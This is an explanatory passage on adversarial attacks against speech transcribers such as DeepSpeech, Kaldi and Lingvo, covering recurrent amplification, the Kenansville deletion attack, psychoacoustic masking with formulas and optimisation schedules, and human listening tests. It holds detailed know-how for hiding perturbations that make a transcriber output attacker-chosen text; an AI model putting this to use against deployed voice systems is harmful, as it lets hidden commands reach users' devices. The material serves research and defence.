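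A test on a real transcriber gives some indirect evidence for the accumulation argument. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) added white noise to 100 recordings of single words and sent them to Google's speech service. The service got only 35% of them wrong, although the noise had reduced the average audio quality to 1.06 on a telephone-industry scale from 1 (bad) to 5. The researchers did not compare the noise with a gradient-based perturbation of equal size, so the test provides no measured ratio to check the theoretical 126 against.

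### Passing a change from step to step

The simple recurrent layer described earlier computes h_t = g(W v_t + U h_{t−1} + b). If h_{t−1} changes slightly, h_t changes by that amount multiplied by the matrix J_t = D_t U, where D_t is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of g for each unit at step t. J_t is called a Jacobian. By the chain rule, the effect of the input at step k on the state at a later step T is

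∂h_T/∂v_k = J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} D_k W.

Every step in between adds another Jacobian matrix to the product. In a layer with a single unit, each Jacobian is a number. After 50 steps, which is one second of audio in DeepSpeech, a change shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of its original size if every factor is 0.9, and grows to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times its original size if every factor is 1.1.

In a network with many units, the same matrix can shrink changes in one direction and enlarge changes in another. The network may therefore damp almost all random disturbances but still amplify a few, and an attacker can use the gradient to look for them.

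The derivative describes only very small changes, and amplification is limited because an LSTM's output always lies between −1 and 1. A change of 0.001 could grow 117-fold within that range, but a change of 0.1 could not.

An attacker can alter every frame instead of just one, so the effects also accumulate over time. If a one-unit layer with factor a receives a push of size 1 at each of 50 steps, all with the same sign, the final state changes by 1 + a + a² + … + a⁴⁹.

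| Factor per step | One push, 50 steps later | 50 pushes with the same sign | 50 pushes with random signs (typical size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 39.5 | 5.6 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 1,164 | 256 |

At 0.9 the total cannot exceed 10, however long the recording, because near that limit old pushes fade about as fast as new ones arrive. At 0.99 the limit is 100, and the total takes several seconds of audio to approach it.

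*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses this idea to build an attack. It treats the network as a dynamical system and the perturbation as the control input that steers it, so standard optimal control software can compute the perturbation one step at a time. The paper also proves, by constructing one, that an adversarial perturbation exists under certain conditions, but the proof does not establish whether a person would hear it.

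### What gates and saturation do

In an LSTM, the most direct route through time is the state equation, which multiplies the old state by the forget gate at each step. The gate is always below 1, so this route can preserve a change but cannot enlarge it. Any amplification must come from the other route, in which the previous output h_{t−1} helps set the gates and the new content.

An attacker can also weaken the network's memory of the real speech by changing its forget gates. Suppose a perturbation lowers a forget gate from 0.99 to 0.9 for ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The network then keeps 35% of the stored value instead of 90%, so the attacker has erased most of what the earlier audio put there without adding anything to the state.

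A gate whose value is close to 0 or 1 is called saturated, and it is hard to move. The slope of the gate function is f(1 − f), where f is the gate's value. This is 0.25 at 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same small change in the gate's input has about 25 times less effect at 0.99. To bring the gate from 0.99 down to 0.9, the attacker has to lower its input from 4.6 to 2.2. The tanh function also flattens out, from a slope of 1 when its output is 0 to about 0.02 when its output is 0.99.

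Saturation therefore reduces both the influence of a tiny perturbation and the gradient, which measures that influence. A larger perturbation, big enough to move the gate, might still alter the transcript completely, but the gradient at the starting point provides the optimiser with almost no information about this. So a small gradient may mean that the network is robust, or only that gradient descent is a poor way to attack it.

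In their survey *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues argue that recurrence hinders attackers because an attacker has to unroll the network over all its time steps, which may make the gradients explode or vanish. They did not test this separately. Wang, Du and colleagues make a similar claim in *TSFool* about recurrent networks that assign a single label to a time series, a different task from transcription. They attribute the poor performance of existing attacks on these networks to the networks' cyclical computation.

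The obstacle can't be very serious in DeepSpeech, since Carlini and Wagner succeeded in all 1,000 of their attacks on it, possibly because they didn't need the long products of Jacobians. An attacker can make a letter appear in a given frame by changing the audio in and around that frame, and DeepSpeech's 19-frame window connects this audio to the output without going through many recurrent steps.

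### Periodic perturbations

Li and colleagues attribute a more specific claim about recurrence to *RTA3*, a workshop paper by Serrano, Sylla and colleagues (2020). According to that claim, recurrent networks are susceptible to periodic perturbations, which repeat at regular intervals, because these networks have memory and reuse their parameters at every step.

The one-unit layer shows how this could work. Suppose its factor is −0.95, so that a change reverses its sign at each step. The effects of a steady push then mostly cancel, since 1 − 0.95 + 0.90 − … comes to about 0.5. If the push also reverses its sign at each step, its effects add up and the total approaches 20, about 39 times as much.

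Because the network uses the same weights at every time step, a perturbation with one rhythm could in principle work throughout a recording. But the gates and slopes change with the speech, and so does the factor by which each step scales the effect of earlier changes. A rhythm that works in one part of the recording may therefore fail in another. Convolutional layers and transformers also reuse weights across time, so shared weights alone would not produce this effect. The network also needs a state that carries the effect of earlier changes forward.

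Serrano and colleagues tested the idea on DeepSpeech with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network, called an agent, by rewarding it for successful actions. The agent generated perturbations in real time, and any error in the transcript counted as a success. *Deep reinforcement learning based method for surreptitiously generating signals* (Warren, Serrano and Sylla, 2024), a patent by three of the four researchers, describes what is probably the same approach, with an agent that chooses the size of the perturbation.

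The transcripts changed a great deal. Li and colleagues report an average BLEU score of 0.221 between the original and altered transcripts, where 1 would mean identical word sequences. But the audio also seems to have changed a great deal. The average cross-correlation between the clean and altered recordings was only 0.426. If this measure gives 1 for identical recordings, and the perturbation was unrelated to the speech, the perturbation had about 4.5 times the energy of the speech, an SNR of −6.5 dB. The mean square error of 0.017 also suggests a large change, because on samples scaled to lie between −1 and 1 it equals a root-mean-square change of 0.13, which is louder than much ordinary speech.

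Based on these figures, the experiment has little bearing on perturbations that people can't hear. Li and colleagues also report no results for a non-periodic perturbation of the same loudness or for a network without recurrence. The attack clearly disrupted DeepSpeech, but only argument supports the role of periodicity.

### Sound that people do not need

The "Kenansville" attack requires no gradients and no knowledge of the target. Its name comes from a model that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that transcribers rely on parts of speech that people can do without, and tested this by deleting the weakest parts of a recording:

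- A discrete Fourier transform splits the recording into frequency components.
- The program deletes every component whose intensity is below a threshold and rebuilds the audio from the rest.
- If the transcriber still gets the word right, the program raises the threshold. If not, it lowers the threshold to restore some of the sound.

This binary search takes at most 15 queries. A second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording itself rather than from fixed frequencies.

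Deleting sound is also a perturbation, with δ equal to minus the deleted components. At an SNR of 20 dB, δ has 1% of the recording's energy. Deleting that 1% can remove a large part of the spectrum, because the energy of speech is concentrated in a few strong frequencies. If a tenth of the components held 99% of the energy, an attacker could delete the other nine tenths and keep the SNR at 20 dB.

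The logarithm in feature extraction may make such deletions more damaging. When the energy in a weak band falls from 1 to 0.01, its logarithm drops by 4.6, the same as when a strong band falls from 1,000 to 10. Removing sound that a listener would hardly miss can therefore change the network's input substantially. Abdullah and colleagues did not test the logarithm's effect separately, but they offer a related explanation for why deleting Fourier components caused the most errors in vowels, whereas the other method affected all speech sounds about equally. Many transcribers compute their features with a Fourier transform, so deleting its components changes those features directly. Each component in the other method mixes several frequencies, so removing one may not remove any frequency completely.

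In their main test, Abdullah and colleagues attacked recordings of the 1,000 most common English words on five systems: two Google models, Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's DeepSpeech and CMU Sphinx. All the attacks eventually caused errors in at least 85% of the words, with less distortion than the compression used in 2G phone calls, which the researchers took as the limit of comprehension. Sphinx, which relies mostly on older statistical methods and makes little use of deep learning, withstood both versions of the attack better than DeepSpeech. But it failed too, so this kind of weakness evidently doesn't depend on a recurrent layer.

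They also estimated how well the altered recordings would transfer between systems by counting the share of recordings made for one system that had at least the average distortion needed to fool another. For recordings made for Google's phone-call model, the most robust of the five, the estimate was at least 42% for every other system. For transfer from DeepSpeech to that Google model, it was 3%. So mainly the recordings that have lost more sound should transfer.

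To check that people still understood the speech, Abdullah and colleagues had 61 participants transcribe a partly altered one-minute conversation over the phone. Mean accuracy was 90% for the altered speech and 98% for the rest. They call this difference not significant because its p-value of 0.024 is above the 0.01 threshold they chose when planning the study. It would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Their table gives different figures for the altered speech, 56 of 61 correct for a male voice and 61 of 61 for a female one, which average 96%. By either set of figures, most participants understood the words, but the researchers did not ask them whether they noticed anything odd about the sound.

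The attack did much worse in a later test. Olivier and Raj ran the Fourier version against LSTM and transformer models on LibriSpeech's clean test set of audiobook recordings. It barely raised the word error rate at SNRs above 20 dB, and below that, listeners could easily hear the damage. Olivier and Raj point out that the two studies used different data and different measures of distortion. The examples that Abdullah and colleagues released also sounded worse than LibriSpeech even before the attack, so the method may work best on speech that is already hard to transcribe.

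The studies may conflict less than they seem. With singular spectrum analysis, all five systems in the original test got at least half the words wrong by the time the mean square error reached 0.0100. If the samples were scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a recording with that much error has an SNR of at most 20 dB, and speech at a typical level would have a far lower one. Single words are also easier to attack than sentences, because the transcriber has no neighbouring words to use as context. The Kenansville results show that removing weak components can mislead a transcriber, but on clean, continuous speech the effect seems to be small when the change is too quiet for people to notice.

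### Whether recurrent layers spread errors or dampen them

Transcribers without recurrent layers can also be vulnerable. *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack*, for example, uses short noise bursts to cause errors in Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper, which both process audio with transformers. Decoders can add weaknesses too, and Lu and colleagues attribute the failures of their LAS model to attention. Two further experiments in the Kenansville paper bear on whether recurrent layers make a transcriber more vulnerable.

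Abdullah and colleagues tested whether damage to a single speech sound spreads to other words. They used 240 recorded sentences containing 7,600 speech sounds, averaging 31 milliseconds each. They discarded half the components of one sound at a time and compared the new transcript with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both contain the same words in the same proportions.

| System | Mean similarity after altering one sound |
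|---|---|
| Wit | 0.36 |
| DeepSpeech | 0.4 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.7 |
| Google's standard model | 0.78 |

They estimate that altering one sound can make Wit get the next seven words wrong, and say this happens because the model uses earlier words to predict later ones. The similarity score can't establish that, because it ignores where in the sentence errors occur. In one of their examples, they altered the first "o" in "then the choreographer must arbitrate", and Google's model returned "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The error spread backwards, and the words after "choreographer" were unaffected. A bidirectional layer could cause this, but so could a decoder that revises its earlier predictions.

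The damage spread less in Deep Speech 2, which has several recurrent layers, than in Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which has one, so this comparison doesn't suggest that more recurrence means more spreading. But the systems differ in other ways too. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the features may be responsible, since DeepSpeech uses MFCCs and Deep Speech 2 learns its own from a spectrogram. Their version of Deep Speech 2 also ran without a language model.

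The other experiment traced the change through Deep Speech 2 layer by layer. For each pair of original and altered words, x and x*, they computed

Δh^l = ‖h^l(x) − h^l(x*)‖₂ / ‖h^l(x)‖₂,

where h^l is the output of layer l, and averaged the result over all pairs. The relative change was largest in the convolutional layers, which come first and extract features from the spectrogram. It fell as soon as the signal reached the recurrent layers, although enough remained at the output to change the transcript. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the weakness, and that context from the surrounding audio helps the recurrent layers correct local damage.

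Of the two, this is the more direct evidence of what recurrent layers do to a perturbation, and here they dampened it. But the method deletes weak components regardless of how the network will respond. A white-box attacker searches for the few directions in which the recurrent layers amplify a change, and the average over Kenansville recordings does not show how strong that amplification could be.

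## Hiding a perturbation beneath speech: the Kaldi and Lingvo experiments

An attacker who follows the gradient can choose which moments and frequencies of a recording to perturb. Carlini and Wagner capped the perturbation's peak regardless of moment or frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, observe that such a cap leads to a small amount of noise throughout the clip. Some of that noise falls in pauses, where no speech masks it.

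*TransferBreaker* (2026) measured the effect on about four hours of altered Polish speech. The perturbation had only 1/500 of the energy of the speech, an SNR of 27 dB, and was spread evenly over time. A computed intelligibility score stayed at 0.97 out of 1. But a computed quality score was 3.0 on a scale that runs to about 4.5, mainly because a faint hiss remained in the silences between words.

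Two groups replaced the cap with a model of human hearing. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recognition toolkit. Qin and colleagues attacked a model built with Lingvo, a Google framework. Both groups took their hearing model from audio compression. An MP3 encoder estimates how much it can distort the sound at each frequency and moment without a listener noticing, and saves space by distorting the sound up to that limit. An attacker can hide a perturbation within the same limit.

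### What louder sound hides

Even in silence, a sound has to reach a minimum level before anyone hears it. Qin and colleagues approximate this threshold in quiet, in decibels of sound pressure, as

ATH(f) = 3.64 (f/1000)^−0.8 − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 (f/1000)⁴,

with f in hertz. The formula gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, close to where hearing is most sensitive.

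Each place along the membrane of the inner ear responds to a limited range of frequencies, so the ear works like a bank of overlapping filters. When a loud sound already strongly excites a filter, a quiet sound in the same filter makes no noticeable difference, an effect called frequency masking. The level a quiet sound must reach to be heard beside the loud sound, or masker, is the masking threshold, which rises as the masker gets louder.

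The filters get wider as frequency rises, and the Bark scale takes roughly one filter width as its unit:

b(f) = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²).

Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers almost a whole Bark, while going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only 0.14. Audio with 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, or about 21 Bark.

A sound tends to mask higher frequencies more than lower ones. Moore's chapter *Psychoacoustics* describes experiments in which a narrow band of noise hid tones well above its own frequency but few below it, and louder noise hid tones even further above. Noise is also a stronger masker than a tone. Noise at 80 dB can hide a tone at about 76 dB in the same band, whereas a tone at 80 dB may hide noise only up to about 56 dB.

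A masker also hides sounds that come just before or after it, an effect called temporal masking. According to Moore, masking of later sounds fades to nothing within 100 to 200 milliseconds. Masking of earlier sounds is weaker and less well understood, and practised listeners often show little or none. Qin and colleagues model only frequency masking.

### Computing the threshold

Their procedure comes from *Principles of Psychoacoustics*, a book chapter by Lin and Abdulla (2015). It first cuts the recording into overlapping windows of N = 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the previous one. At 16,000 samples per second, each window lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one begins every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform then turns each window into 1,025 frequency bins, 7.8 Hz apart.

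If s_x(k) is the value in bin k, its power in decibels is p_x(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s_x(k)/N|². A digital file contains no information about how loudly someone will play it, so the model assumes a level. It shifts the whole spectrum until the loudest bin stands at 96 dB:

p̄_x(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_x(k).

The paper's notation does not specify whether the maximum is taken over one window or the whole recording. A pause is quieter than a vowel on this scale only if the maximum is taken over the whole recording.

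A bin counts as a masker if it meets three criteria:

- Its level is at least as high as that of the bins on either side.
- It reaches the threshold in quiet.
- It is the loudest bin within half a Bark.

The procedure then adds the energy of the two neighbouring bins to the masker's own, which gives its level P. If the masker sits at b on the Bark scale and the quieter sound lies Δb away, the masker hides that sound up to

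T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 b + S(Δb).

The spreading function S describes how masking falls off with distance, using two straight lines:

- S = 27 Δb, if the quieter sound is at or below the masker's frequency (Δb ≤ 0)
- S = (−27 + 0.37 max(P − 40, 0)) Δb, if it is above

Below the masker's frequency, the threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark, whatever the masker's level. Above it, the drop is equally steep for a masker of 40 dB, but only about 12 dB per Bark for one of 80 dB. The constants in T are those for a tone because Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, even where the speech is noisy. Tones mask less than noise does, so this keeps the estimate cautious.

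Finally, the model combines all the maskers with the threshold in quiet:

θ_x = 10 log₁₀ (10^(ATH/10) + Σ_j 10^(T_j/10)).

The sum is over energies, so two maskers that each allow 50 dB at some frequency together allow 53 dB.

### One loud tone

Suppose a window contains a single tone at 1,000 Hz, which falls exactly on bin 128. Normalisation puts it at 96 dB. The Hann window that Qin and colleagues apply before the Fourier transform leaves a quarter as much power in each neighbouring bin, so adding the neighbours gives P = 97.8 dB. The tone lies at 8.5 Bark, and the constants subtract 8.4 dB. The upward slope is −27 + 0.37 × 57.8, or −5.6 dB per Bark.

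| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −3.8 Bark | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 800 Hz | −1.4 Bark | 4.2 dB | 52.4 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 3.4 dB | 89.4 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.6 Bark | −0.3 dB | 63.5 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | 8.7 Bark | −3.4 dB | 40.2 dB |

An octave below, the tone hides practically nothing. An octave above, it hides everything up to 63.5 dB.

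If the tone has an amplitude of 10,000 and the perturbation is a second tone with an amplitude of 100, the perturbation's relative level is −40 dB at any frequency, or 56 dB on the normalised scale. At 2,000 Hz, it is 7.5 dB below the threshold, and the model predicts that nobody hears it. At 500 Hz, it is 50 dB above the threshold and would be easy to hear. Both perturbations have the same peak amplitude, so a limit on peak amplitude can't distinguish them.

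The same asymmetry suggests why masked sound can still change a transcript. A transcriber's filter bank measures each band's energy almost independently of a loud sound several bands below. If the speech has 40 dB in a band near 2,000 Hz and the attacker adds masked noise at 60 dB, the band's energy rises about a hundredfold. The network then receives a very different feature, although the listener should notice nothing.

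Schönherr and colleagues point out, though, that a perturbation has to use the frequencies on which the recognizer was trained, unlike a hidden watermark, which can go wherever listeners won't notice it.

### Penalising only the audible part

Qin and colleagues turn the threshold into a loss. They put the perturbation's power on the same scale as the speech, p̄_δ(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_δ(k), and compute for each window

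ℓ_θ(x, δ) = (1/1025) Σ_k max(p̄_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero up to a limit and rises beyond it. In the example, a perturbation bin at 56 dB adds nothing to the sum at 2,000 Hz but adds 49.7 at 500 Hz. Making noise quieter once it is under the threshold does not reduce this loss, so the optimiser can let the noise be as loud as the threshold allows.

The full objective is

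ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ),

where ℓ_net is low when the network outputs the attacker's text y, and α sets the importance of staying hidden.

The logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them and compared powers instead of decibels. This changes what the loss penalises most, an effect they don't discuss. An excess of 0.1 dB over a 60 dB threshold adds about 23,000 to the sum of powers, while an excess of 20 dB over a 10 dB threshold, which might occur in a pause, adds only 990. The loss therefore penalises slight excesses beneath loud speech much more than large ones in near-silence, where a listener is more likely to notice them.

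### Why the attack needs two stages

Minimising both terms from the start did not work well. Without a limit on its size, the perturbation can become very large before it fools the network. Reducing it below the threshold then removes much of the sound that produces the target text. Qin and colleagues found it far easier to start from a small perturbation that already produced the target text.

In the first stage, they set α to zero and run 1,000 steps, lowering a cap on the perturbation's peak amplitude after each success, as Carlini and Wagner did.

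The second stage removes the cap and adds the masking loss, initially weighted by α = 0.05, for another 4,000 steps. Every 20 steps, the program multiplies α by 1.2 if the transcript matches the target. Every 50 steps, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the transcript does not match. Ten successful checks in a row raise α about sixfold, so the masking loss gains weight until the attack begins to fail. The program checks for failure less often to give the network loss time to recover.

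With no cap, the perturbation may end up with a higher peak than it had after the first stage, because the optimiser can move energy out of the pauses and under loud vowels. By Carlini and Wagner's measure, this could look like a worse attack, even if people hear less of the perturbation.

### The result on Lingvo

The Lingvo model follows the LAS design, with an LSTM decoder and convolutional layers added to the LSTM encoder. Its cross-entropy loss sums the negative log-probability of each piece of the target text given the pieces before it. Because the model uses attention, the attacker does not have to assign letters to frames.

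Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 clips at random from LibriSpeech's clean test set and paired each with the transcript of another recording. For example, the attack had to make the system transcribe a clip about a woman's duties and leisure as a sentence about a poor old man called Will.

| Audio | Compared with | Sentences fully correct | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What the speaker said | 58.6% | 4.47% |
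| Altered | What the attacker chose | 100% | 0% |

The model transcribed the attacker's sentences more reliably than what the speakers actually said. This comparison favors the attacker, who could keep adjusting each clip until the model got the text right, whereas the model had only one attempt at the original speech. The error rate on clean speech still shows that the attack worked on a good transcriber.

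The targets were also easier than some of Carlini and Wagner's. Each was about as long as the original transcript, since Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a twenty-word one. Carlini and Wagner had made DeepSpeech transcribe up to 50 characters per second of audio, so the two 100% success rates were achieved on different tasks.

The success rate doesn't measure whether the perturbations were hidden. The masking loss penalizes energy above the masking threshold but doesn't prevent it, and a clip counts as a success whenever the network outputs the target transcript, however much of that energy remains. Qin and colleagues don't report how much remains. They rely on listening tests, in which people noticed these perturbations much less often than Carlini and Wagner's. None of the examples still worked after simulated playback in a room.

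### Kaldi and the hybrid recognizer

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a system with a different kind of memory. Kaldi combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, which moves through a finite list of states and chooses the next state using only the current one. Each state stands for part of a speech sound in its context. The network estimates how well each state fits the audio in a frame. A search then combines these estimates with a pronunciation dictionary and a grammar to find the most probable sequence of words.

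Training determines what an LSTM's state stores. In the hybrid system, most of the memory is the current position in a search graph that engineers largely designed by hand. An attacker therefore only has to make the network favour the right Markov state in each frame, without steering a recurrent state, and the search will assemble the words.

This requires deciding which state belongs in which frame, much as in the second stage of the DeepSpeech attack. Schönherr and colleagues use forced alignment, a standard Kaldi procedure that finds the best timing for a given text in a recording. If no alignment fits, they divide the clip equally among the states. They then compute gradients back through the network and the feature extraction to the waveform.

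They derive their thresholds H(t, k) from the hearing model of an MP3 encoder and set the loudest point of the recording to 95 dB. At each time t and frequency k, they compute how much room the current perturbation D leaves:

Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ.

The tolerance λ lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. The program sets negative values to zero, scales the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result. It also multiplies the gradient by a scaled copy of H, so that most of the change goes where masking is strongest.

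Qin and colleagues' penalty reduces audible noise, whereas the scaling in the Kaldi attack only stops adding noise where the limit has already been reached and does not remove any excess. Changes at one frequency also spread to neighbouring frequencies, so some noise can exceed the limit even with a tolerance of zero.

### How often the Kaldi attack worked

Schönherr and colleagues trained Kaldi on more than 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. In a test on 70 clips, an attack without hearing thresholds produced transcripts with a WER of only 1.43%, measured against the attacker's sentence. Adding the thresholds with a tolerance of 20 dB raised the WER to 64.29%, and forced alignment lowered it to 36.43%. Better alignment also reduced the audible noise, presumably because the audio needed less change at each moment.

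Their main test used 72 speech clips and 70 music clips. The error rates below again use the attacker's sentence as the reference.

| Tolerance λ | Speech, 500 steps | Speech, 1,000 steps | Music, 500 steps | Mean excess in speech, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 1.79% | 1.04% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 5.00% | 13.89% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 22.32% | 31.77% | 5.49 dB |
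| 10 dB | 92.69% | 76.96% | 60.07% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 128.93% | 77.08% | 3.05 dB |

The last column gives their measure of audible noise, which is how far the noise exceeds the hearing threshold, averaged over all times and frequencies. (The printed definition reverses the sign, but the values make sense only as an excess.) Even with no tolerance, the average excess was 3 dB. A tolerance of 20 dB lets the noise reach 100 times the threshold power, and 40 dB lets it reach 10,000 times.

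Under strict limits, a fixed number of steps was not enough for most clips. In another experiment, the program checked the transcript every 100 steps and stopped once it matched the target exactly, or after 5,000 steps. It ran 100 random pairs of audio and target for each setting. Success rates ranged from 91%, for music with no tolerance, to 98%, for speech with a tolerance of 40 dB. The "up to 98%" in the paper's abstract is therefore the rate at the loosest threshold in that experiment.

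The targets in that experiment had at most six speech sounds per second, while ordinary speech usually has ten or more. In one example, a 21-word sentence about a Disney project became "I am a space invader coming for you". Accuracy was highest at about four sounds per second and fell at higher rates.

Successful examples had an average SNR of 21.8 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB and 19.4 dB with no tolerance, so the strictest setting added more noise relative to the speech. It needed more steps, and each step could add energy. Yet it had the smallest excess over the hearing threshold, as the masking argument predicts, because the total energy of the noise can grow while the audible part shrinks.

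MP3 compression should remove much of what listeners can't hear, so Schönherr and colleagues also tried it on their adversarial examples. Compression garbled the attacker's transcription but did not restore the original one. They suspect that training a recognizer on compressed audio would only force attackers to use more audible perturbations.

Qin and colleagues decline to compare the two attacks directly because the systems differ so much. The experiments still suggest that hiding a perturbation does not depend on recurrence, because it worked both on an attention model with many LSTM layers and on a hybrid that relies mostly on a Markov model for sequence memory. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) uses a similar penalty against a transformer-based transcriber. Its penalty is the square root of the summed squares of the excess instead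 of the average, which penalizes a few large excesses more than many small ones.

The method has also spread beyond transcription. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses the hinge loss to protect recordings from voice cloning. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses masking thresholds with tolerances from 0 to 40 dB to attack systems that remove background noise. As a defense, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) shapes random noise to the same masking thresholds.

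### Where the hearing model can be wrong

The threshold in quiet is an average. Moore notes that a person's threshold at a given frequency can be as much as 20 dB above or below the mean and still count as normal. A perturbation just under the average curve during a pause in speech may therefore be well above a sensitive listener's threshold.

Playback level is a larger problem, and turning the volume down doesn't necessarily make the perturbation harder to notice. In the example with the 1,000 Hz tone, the model allows noise of up to 63.5 dB at 2,000 Hz, assuming that the tone plays at 96 dB, but most people listen at lower levels. If someone turns the volume down by 36 dB, the tone plays at 60 dB and the noise at 27.5 dB. However, a quieter tone masks a narrower range of frequencies. By the same formulas, the upward slope steepens from 5.6 to 19 dB per Bark, and the tone no longer masks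 anything at 2,000 Hz. The threshold there falls to −0.3 dB, almost 28 dB below the noise. Real speech has maskers at many frequencies, so the error should usually be smaller than with a lone tone.

The two straight lines are themselves an approximation. Between 500 and 1,000 Hz, the lower slope is about 100 dB per octave, within the range of 55 to 240 dB that Moore gives for measured masking patterns. Because that range is so wide, a single fixed slope will overestimate masking in some cases and underestimate it in others.

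The long analysis window also introduces a timing error. Speech often contains gaps of around 50 milliseconds, for example while the lips are closed before a "p". Even when a 128-millisecond window is centred on such a gap, it includes speech from both sides at up to two-thirds of full strength. The model treats everything in the window as simultaneous, so it allows noise in the gap as if the surrounding vowels were sounding there. The vowel before the gap hides some of that noise, because masking persists for a while after a sound ends. The sound after the gap hides much less of it, and a practised listener may hear the noise just before the "p".

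## Whether people can hear the change

A masking threshold predicts what an average listener will hear, and checking that prediction requires playing the altered clips to people. The result depends a great deal on what the experimenter asks them. A listener may notice nothing odd in a clip heard alone, pick it out when the original is played next to it, and still not know what text the attacker wants the network to produce.

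### Three questions about the same clips

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed control questions with obvious answers. They used 100 of their masked examples, the original recordings, and examples they made with Carlini and Wagner's method for the same target texts. Each participant answered 20 questions in one of three experiments. Participants were told to wear headphones and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

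| Question | Unaltered audio | Masked examples | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: is there any background noise? | 19% said yes | 23% said yes | 66% said yes |
| Altered clip and original: which sounds more natural? | (chance is 50%) | 66% chose the original | 82% chose the original |
| Two clips: are they identical? | 85% said yes | 76% said yes | 24% said yes |

The single-clip question comes closest to a real attack, since a victim normally has no original to compare with. Speech recordings contain some noise, and listeners can't tell whether a faint hiss comes from the microphone or an attacker. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. If participants and clip types were evenly distributed, each percentage comes from about 170 answers, and the 95% interval for the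 four-point difference runs from roughly −5 to +13 points.

In the second experiment, participants knew that one clip was a modified version of the other. Both clips contained the same recording noise, so any difference between them must come from the attack. A listener who hears no difference still picks the original half the time. A score of 66% would therefore result if people heard the difference in about a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). For Carlini and Wagner's method, the same calculation gives about two thirds of the pairs.

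Qin and colleagues call the third experiment the most difficult. Participants reported a difference in 24% of the pairs with a masked example, but also in 15% of the identical pairs. After a similar correction for false alarms, they detected only about 11% of the masked examples, well below the one-third implied by the second experiment. This is probably because an unsure listener can answer "identical", whereas a forced choice makes that listener act on even a faint impression. The forced choice is therefore probably the more sensitive test.

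"Imperceptible" fairly describes the masked examples when people hear them alone, but not when they hear them beside the original. The examples therefore don't meet the paper's own definition, which requires that people cannot tell an imperceptible example apart from the original.

With practice, participants got better at distinguishing altered from clean audio. The improvement in the second half of the session was significant, but only about 3%. Twenty questions were too few to show how much a listener would improve after hearing hundreds of examples.

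### Hearing noise and hearing words

Schönherr and colleagues tested whether their attack on Kaldi made speech harder to understand. In a soundproofed chamber, 22 listeners with headphones each transcribed 21 clips: nine originals, nine altered versions, and three that contained only the perturbation. The listeners made a fair number of mistakes because none were native English speakers and the texts came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips.

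The listeners' error rate was far above 100% when measured against the attacker's text. The only matching words were short, common ones such as "is" and "in", which the original sentences also contained. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation when it was played alone. The attacker's sentence therefore stayed hidden, but the perturbation may still have been audible, because a person can transcribe a sentence perfectly while hearing a hiss throughout.

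A second test measured sound quality with a standard procedure called MUSHRA, in which people rate several versions of a clip from 0 to 100 against the original. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, called the anchor, which help to identify careless participants. Schönherr and colleagues collected ratings from 30 people and discarded those from three. They used nine sets of clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set included masked examples with tolerances of 0, 20 and 40 dB, and an unmasked example as the anchor.

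Listeners almost always gave the originals 100 and scored the unmasked examples lowest. The masked examples scored significantly higher than the unmasked ones, but usually below the original. The exception was one birdsong clip, whose masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original. The strictest setting averaged slightly higher than the other two, but only its advantage over the 40 dB tolerance was significant. Schönherr and colleagues note that, in an attack, the listener would not have the original for comparison.

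*Dompteur* (2021) used the same kind of test for the opposite purpose, to check whether its defence forces attackers to make changes that people can hear. The researchers compared attacks on the defended system with masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi, choosing successful examples with high signal-to-noise ratios. They concluded from the ratings that the defence makes the perturbations audible.

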